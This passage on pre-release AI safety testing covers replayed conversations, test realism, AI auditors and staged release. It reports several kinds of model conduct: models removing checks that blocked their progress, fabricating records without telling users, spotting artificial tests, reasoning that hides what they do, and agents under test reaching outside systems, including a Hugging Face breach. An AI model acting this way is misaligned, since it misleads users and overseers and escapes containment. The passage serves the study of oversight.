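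The method is less suited to misconduct that is rare or new. A replayed conversation contains only the opportunities a user gave an earlier model. If the new model can do much more, or if people start to trust it with more, the old conversations will not include the situations that matter most. The main forecasts also left out business customers and programming work, where agents have more freedom. Some checks depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what it is doing.

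Tests also have to keep becoming more realistic. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that each generation of models is better at detecting inconsistencies, so a simulation that seemed real to one may look artificial to the next. Even a test that uses real conversations can look artificial if the simulated replies from other programs don't fit together. OpenAI also uses other AI agents as auditors, with a great deal of computing power to search for failures. They have caught models removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. They can find misconduct that no fixed test includes, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that a model is free of it.

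Staged release works only if the early stages are contained. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* mentions one such incident, a breach of the developer platform Hugging Face. These failures were serious, but people found them and could respond.

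Carlsmith and the advocates of staged release disagree mainly about whether dangerous conduct will keep appearing first in small, visible failures. Developers can learn from such failures, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but they will get no warning if a system behaves well at every stage until it has an opportunity that no earlier stage offered.
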